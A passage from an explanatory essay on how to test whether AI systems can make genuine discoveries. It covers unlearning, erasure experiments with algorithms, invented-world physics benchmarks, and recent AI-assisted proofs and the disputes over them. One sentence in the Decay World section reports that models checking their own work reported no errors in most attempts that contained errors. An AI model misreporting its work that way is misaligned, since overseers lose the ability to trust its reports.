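5. The model receives permitted axioms and tools and tries to derive the result. A proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof, or a hidden set of tests checks a program.

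The last step avoids the problems of a model judge, since a passage can't pass a proof checker merely by sounding like Einstein. Yang therefore suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms. His paper is a proposal and contains no experiment.

Many unlearning methods reverse ordinary training. In its simplest form, the training program adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

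(average of log p over answers to forget) − λ × (average of log p over answers to keep).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and λ sets how much weight the program puts on keeping other knowledge. The first part lowers the probability that the model writes "slow" after "a moving clock runs". The second protects its answers on other topics, such as the speed of sound. A model can satisfy both parts by learning to avoid a few phrases, without losing the idea behind them.

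### Why complete removal is hard

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, measured how far forgetting spreads from one wording of a question to another. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims, taken from scientific papers that were probably in the models' training data. They then trained a model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. In one experiment on computer science papers, the share of exact answers fell from 94% to 58% on the first set, but only from 89% to 88% on the second.

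Stronger unlearning can do more damage elsewhere. In an experiment on medical papers, another method cut one model's accuracy from 72% to 27% on the set it was trained to forget, and from 56% to 15% on the other set. But the model's score on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, also fell from 65% to 47%. If a model damaged this way failed to derive relativity, nobody could tell whether it lacked the insight or had lost some of its knowledge of physics.

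*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that further training on harmless text, with none of the target material in it, can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. Its standard for successful unlearning is a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the target material. Unlearning relativity is supposed to make that retraining unnecessary, so examiners would have no retrained model to compare theirs with.

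Relativity also has an especially large forget-closure, because traces of the theory appear throughout modern writing. Under Yang's definition, the forget-closure also includes intermediate results that imply the target. Einstein's two postulates together imply special relativity, and physicists had already stated each of them separately. If the examiner removes everything that implies the theory, the model has nothing left to derive it from. The examiner would therefore have to decide which ideas a physicist of 1904 could have used, which requires much of the same historical work as building a historical model.

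### An erasure test with algorithms

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have run Yang's full test, which includes a proof checker, or tried it on a theory of physics. But Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a partial version on 20 well-known algorithms, including Yang's example, the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for finding a word in a long text.

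The researchers used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained a separate version of each model for each algorithm, using a model judge to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. Each altered model then made 128 attempts at programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. The model could run code, and after a failed submission it received criticism from another copy of itself. A program counted as a success if it passed the tests within a time limit.

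Without hints, the three models failed every attempt to recover nine of the 20 algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt. With step-by-step hints, they recovered Knuth–Morris–Pratt in 31% to 86% of attempts, so they could still write the program once someone had explained the idea.

The successes don't show that the models invented the algorithms. Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route was among those they recovered most often, with success rates of 56% and 88% for the two models that write out their reasoning. It was also the algorithm they had forgotten least, since more than a quarter of their answers to direct questions still contained something about it. The problem statement also gave the required speed of the algorithm, which Dijkstra had to find out for himself.

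Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some memory probably remained. The rates are an upper limit only if unlearning did no other harm, and in some cases it did. The largest model, Gemma-4-12B, scored 82% on competition mathematics before unlearning and 46% after unlearning one algorithm for undoing a step in data compression. It never recovered that algorithm without hints, perhaps because it had become worse at mathematics.

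A simpler experiment left the models' parameters unchanged and only prevented the models from writing the algorithm's name. This lowered the average success rate of four models by 23 percentage points. A name apparently helps a model retrieve the method, which would also help explain why hiding names had such a large effect in the disguise test.

### Invented worlds

If the examiner makes up the laws, the model has no answer to recall, so none has to be erased. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses secret random numbers to generate simulated systems in 20 domains, including ecology, chemical reactions and waves. In most domains, the generator also discards any system whose equations match one of 300 known laws.

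In one ecology system, the model could measure two populations and change the supply of nutrients. Its instructions didn't mention that each population lived on a hidden resource that the other one used up. The model had to discover this with a limited budget of experiments, such as suddenly adding animals or holding one population fixed. It then wrote equations, and the benchmark's software calculated the best values for their constants.

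The equations were scored on a hidden test, where they had to predict what would happen outside the range of the model's experiments, after new interventions, and over much longer periods. To pass, they had to keep their error below about a tenth of the system's variation.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Ji and colleagues examined the 490 failures by fitting the true equations to the data each model had collected. In 55% of cases the fitted equations passed the hidden test, which means the model had enough data but hadn't found the right form for the equations. The data were inadequate in only 9% of cases.

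A model could also find the right variables and still get the equations wrong. In a network with 12 parts, GPT-6 Astra and a DeepSeek model both identified all 16 connections. GPT-6 Astra correctly modelled the influence of one part on another as levelling off, and passed, but the DeepSeek model treated it as growing in a straight line and failed badly. In the ecology system, the same DeepSeek model revised its equations until their error on its own experiments fell by 76%. On the hidden test, however, their error rose from 0.29 to 126, because the new equations made a population grow without limit under conditions the model had never tried.

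A model can pass without finding the true mechanism. GPT-6 Astra passed the ecology test with equations that mixed up which population used which resource. Ji and colleagues accept this because they score predictions, but by that standard Lorentz's and Einstein's theories would get the same mark, since they make the same predictions.

### Physics with different laws

Most systems in UNSATZ are unfamiliar but don't contradict what a model has learned. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) uses worlds that do. In one, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment they let go. In "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system, such as the swing of a spring or the temperature of a cup, shrinks by 1% a second. A third world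 follows Aristotle's mechanics, a real theory that appears in the models' training data, usually as an example of a mistake.

Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of a world and had to find its rules without using words such as "energy" or "inertia". In separate sessions, it then made the rules precise, predicted what would happen in new situations, and looked for errors in its own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried every world five times. Together they passed 6 of 15 attempts in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

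The marking was so strict that GPT-5.5 failed three of its five attempts in the F = mv world for repetitive or badly organised rules, even though it got the physics right every time. On physics alone, the three models would have passed nine of the 15 attempts. More seriously, Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five attempts.

Decay World shows more clearly how familiar physics can interfere. A spring that swings 10 cm at first should swing 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. A model that slips back into ordinary physics may assume that the spring's *energy* shrinks by 1% a second. Energy is proportional to the square of the swing, so this would give about 6.1 cm. Of the models' 60 numerical predictions, 23 had the wrong ratio, most often because of this kind of slip, but none had the wrong direction. In at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error, the models reported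 none.

### ARIA's Albert

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a longer test of Albert, a system in which one copy of a language model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. Albert had up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds. Each world had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules.

Using GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of causes and effects, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds.

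These scores are generous. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with five true rules and 20 false ones would get full marks. ARIA has kept the rules secret to protect the test, so outsiders can't check how unusual they are. ARIA also warns that models which help design such worlds may make them easier for other models to solve.

### What each approach gives up

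| Approach | What the examiner controls | What can still help the model | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | The wording of the problem | Recognisable equations | The meaning that names carry |
| Erasure | What the model can readily recall | Paraphrases, consequences and traces of memory | Some of the model's other abilities |
| Invented worlds | The laws and the data | Familiar kinds of law | The historical setting |

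Invented worlds protect best against recall, and their builders can make new ones whenever the old ones leak. They are clearly the best of the three for testing whether a model can investigate something unfamiliar, but they leave out much of what made relativity hard. Ji and colleagues made sure that a model which found the right equations could solve each system within its budget, while physicists in 1904 had no assurance that they could solve their own puzzles.

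Decay World comes closer, because a model has to give up a relation it has used successfully many times. But its observations openly contradict the old physics, whereas no experiment in 1904 forced anyone to give up true time.

UNSATZ also limits which assumptions its models can revise. They can introduce hidden resources, but where a system changes over time, the language for writing equations already treats time as a single quantity. An examiner could build a world in which hot clocks run slower than cold ones, and label all their readings "time". To solve it, a model would have to drop the assumption that the label refers to a single quantity. A modern model would still have an advantage over the physicists of 1904, because its training data covers relativity, including the idea that clocks can disagree.

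## Discoveries that nobody had made before

A language model can't have learned the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Work on open problems is therefore a forward-looking version of the relativity test, and Benrimoh and colleagues planned it as the second stage of their protocol. But examiners have no known answer to check the result against.

### A hypothesis about bacteria

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his group had solved a problem but not yet published the solution. They could therefore give the problem to a machine that hadn't read the solution and compare its answer with their own.

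The problem concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel in particles built like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that it uses to get into a bacterium. A cf-PICI can build a head but not a tail, so it can't infect anything on its own, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Penadés's group discovered that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages, which lets the same DNA enter different species of bacteria.

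In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025), Gottweis, Penades and colleagues asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that uses language models to propose and rank hypotheses, how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the unpublished finding. The system made several suggestions, and people who knew the answer could have picked it out of even a poor list, so it matters that the system itself ranked this one first.

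Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* contrasts the system's two days with the group's years of research. The comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the group also had to confirm the hypothesis in the laboratory.

The system also had a large hint, because it received the group's 2023 paper reporting that these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Critics concluded that the system had everything it needed to find the answer. Penadés agreed that all the pieces were already in print, but he credited the system with putting them together.

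The critics are right that this was a smaller step than the headlines suggested. But the group had written the 2023 paper and still took years to see what followed from it. The system may have missed the supposed limit that had held the humans back. It would then have avoided a false assumption without recognising it as false, which is useful but not much like Einstein's rejection of true time. The examiners could learn more by asking the system again without giving it the 2023 paper.

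### The Erdős conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, you get about 8n pairs. Numbers with more such sums give more pairs, but they are larger, so the grid has to be larger too. The best construction of this kind gives

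n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement.

In May 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models disproved the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of n and a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny for ordinary numbers of points, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture.

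The proof starts from the usual explanation of the grid. Mathematicians treat its points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Both 5 and 13 split into factors of this kind, and combining the factors in different ways gives the different ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i gives 4² + 7², while (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i gives 8² + 1².

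The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon and Bloom, 2026) relates the number of unit distances to a quantity called the root discriminant, which roughly measures how thinly a system's integers are spread. The number of unit distances falls as the root discriminant rises. The root discriminant tends to rise as the systems get larger, which would cancel the benefit of the extra symmetries. But number theorists already knew of infinite towers of ever larger systems in which it stays bounded, and the model used one of those.

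The proof therefore introduced no new kind of mathematical object, but it showed for the first time that these towers could answer a question about points in a plane, which surprised number theorists who knew the towers well. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the result showed that models can have original ideas and carry them through. An essay from the Mathematical Association of America puts more emphasis on the model assuming that Erdős was wrong and continuing to try known methods, though it adds that a graduate student who had done this would be a celebrity. Sendhil Mullainathan's description of the result as a real conceptual advance is compatible with both views. Finding an unexpected use for an old concept is an advance, but a different one from forming a new concept of time.

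OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not built the model for mathematics or targeted this problem specifically. The success is good evidence that such a model can solve a famous problem, but much weaker evidence of how often it can.

### Navier–Stokes and unpublished work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. Smithsonian Magazine describes the result as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like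 spaghetti.

The outside force is essential to the method. Instead of choosing a force and calculating the flow, a mathematician can choose a flow that blows up and calculate the force it needs:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the force. The difficulty is that most flows that blow up need a force that blows up too. OpenAI's proof builds an approximate flow and corrects it repeatedly until the remaining force is smooth. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed this approach, so the basic idea did not come from the model.

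There is also a dispute over unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent a year on similar problems, using Claude and some of OpenAI's tools. Forkast reports that on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blowup with a smooth force for several other fluid equations. The mathematician Terence Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending their approach to Navier–Stokes.

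Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work. By his account, its staff wrote to him offering computing power, pressed him for a meeting, and told him on 6 September that an internal model had the proof. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

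Buckmaster's own dates show that OpenAI had its proof before he and Alpöge released theirs, which rules out the released proof as a source. The remaining possibilities are his prompts and whatever people at OpenAI had heard. Even a rumour that experts were close to a blowup with a smooth force could have helped, by showing which version of the problem to attack and that it justified a great deal of computing. The hint would be similar to the one in Hla's prompts, which told the model that one of the listed assumptions was false, but it wouldn't supply a proof of more than 100 pages.

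Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the proof alone. They would need to see the instructions the agents received, and know when the run began and what the people who started it had heard by then. If a problem is open, a model can't have learned a published answer to it. But people are usually working on a good problem, and parts of their work may reach the model or its operators before publication.

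On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). They proved that a blowup can happen with no outside force.

### The November proofs

Early in November an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem limits how much faster a quantum computer can be at answering yes-or-no questions about random data. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, says human experts have gone through and understood the proof.

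Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but the theorem implies that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent as tables get larger.

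*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic presented its proof in a 70-page paper, with a version for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI's proof followed about four hours later. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report. The report also cites Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who thinks the work goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

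The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper.

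The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis exactly as it was already stated in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. Several separately written checkers then accepted every step.

Alpöge says the argument descends from a method by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

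Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to these repeated zeros. Alpöge and Claude imitated them with a chain of theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says that he had worked out the strategy on a simplified problem and that Claude suggested a very long chain, with about √X lifts for a calculation with numbers up to X. This seems to be a known method rebuilt from other known tools, with at least one new idea to make it work.

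It is too early to be sure of that, because people don't yet understand the proof. Written out as ordinary mathematics, it runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from language models, but it still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't fully prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

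The Riemann proof is also weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the Erdős result is. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the proof seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

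### Solving and understanding

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They also said that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

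A person who proves a famous theorem can nearly always explain the proof, answer questions about it and use its ideas elsewhere, so mathematicians could treat the proof as a valid test of all these abilities. A proof that exists only as code isn't evidence of them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist welcomes the Riemann proof as the start of a new era but says he keeps telling students that the goal is understanding, and that it isn't a race to prove things "by button pressing".

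However, understanding can come later. Alon, Thomas Bloom and other mathematicians produced a shorter and more general version of the Erdős disproof. Bloom asked himself whether the disproof had taught people something about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory has much more to offer geometry than they had suspected. Within five days of Alpöge's release, Claude and a team at Anthropic had cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Shalyt and colleagues also point to Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was opaque until people worked out the geometry behind it and generalised it.

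The medallists' complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of how companies do mathematics than as evidence that the machines had no new ideas. An unreadable proof can contain a new concept, but an examiner can't give the machine credit for it until someone finds it. Shalyt and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which machines develop mathematics that they can't explain to people, and it becomes hard even to recognise a discovery.

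### Choosing what to study

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into solutions and predictions, new laws (such as Kepler's), and new principles or mathematical frameworks (such as general relativity). As of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had successfully introduced a new principle or framework. They also saw a trend away from such discoveries. BACON at least produced formulas that people could read, whereas many of the best-known recent systems predict protein shapes or the weather without giving a law.

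They partly blame training, because language models learn to give answers that people in a field would find plausible, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most of the field at first. The Erdős disproof counts against a strong version of this claim, since the model worked against what most experts believed. But the model had to do so only until it found a proof, whereas Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade.

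Models are improving at a more modest kind of research judgment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran them. They compared it with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 experts, and Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This makes it hard to argue that models can't acquire research judgment. But the researchers set the problems, and each experiment gave the model some feedback on its choices, guidance that a physicist deciding in 1904 whether to question the nature of time did not have.

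A more basic difference between relativity and all these successes is that in 1904 nobody had posed the problem that special relativity solves. People had already stated the mathematical problems exactly, and Penadés's group gave the co-scientist its question. Physicists in 1904 were asking why they couldn't detect the ether, and Lorentz had a good answer. Even Poincaré, who came closest, kept the idea of a true time. Special relativity came from asking what time must be like if the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for every observer, and the algebra that follows from that question is short.

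A proof checker would have been little help in finding that question. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from fixed assumptions, but can't detect when the assumptions need replacing. They propose a system that would adopt temporary assumptions, derive what follows, and change the assumptions when the results contradict each other or the data. Such a system would search for the kind of starting point that Zahavy thinks language models can't reach.

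An examiner could test for this ability on an open problem by giving a machine everything known in some field and letting it decide what questions to ask.
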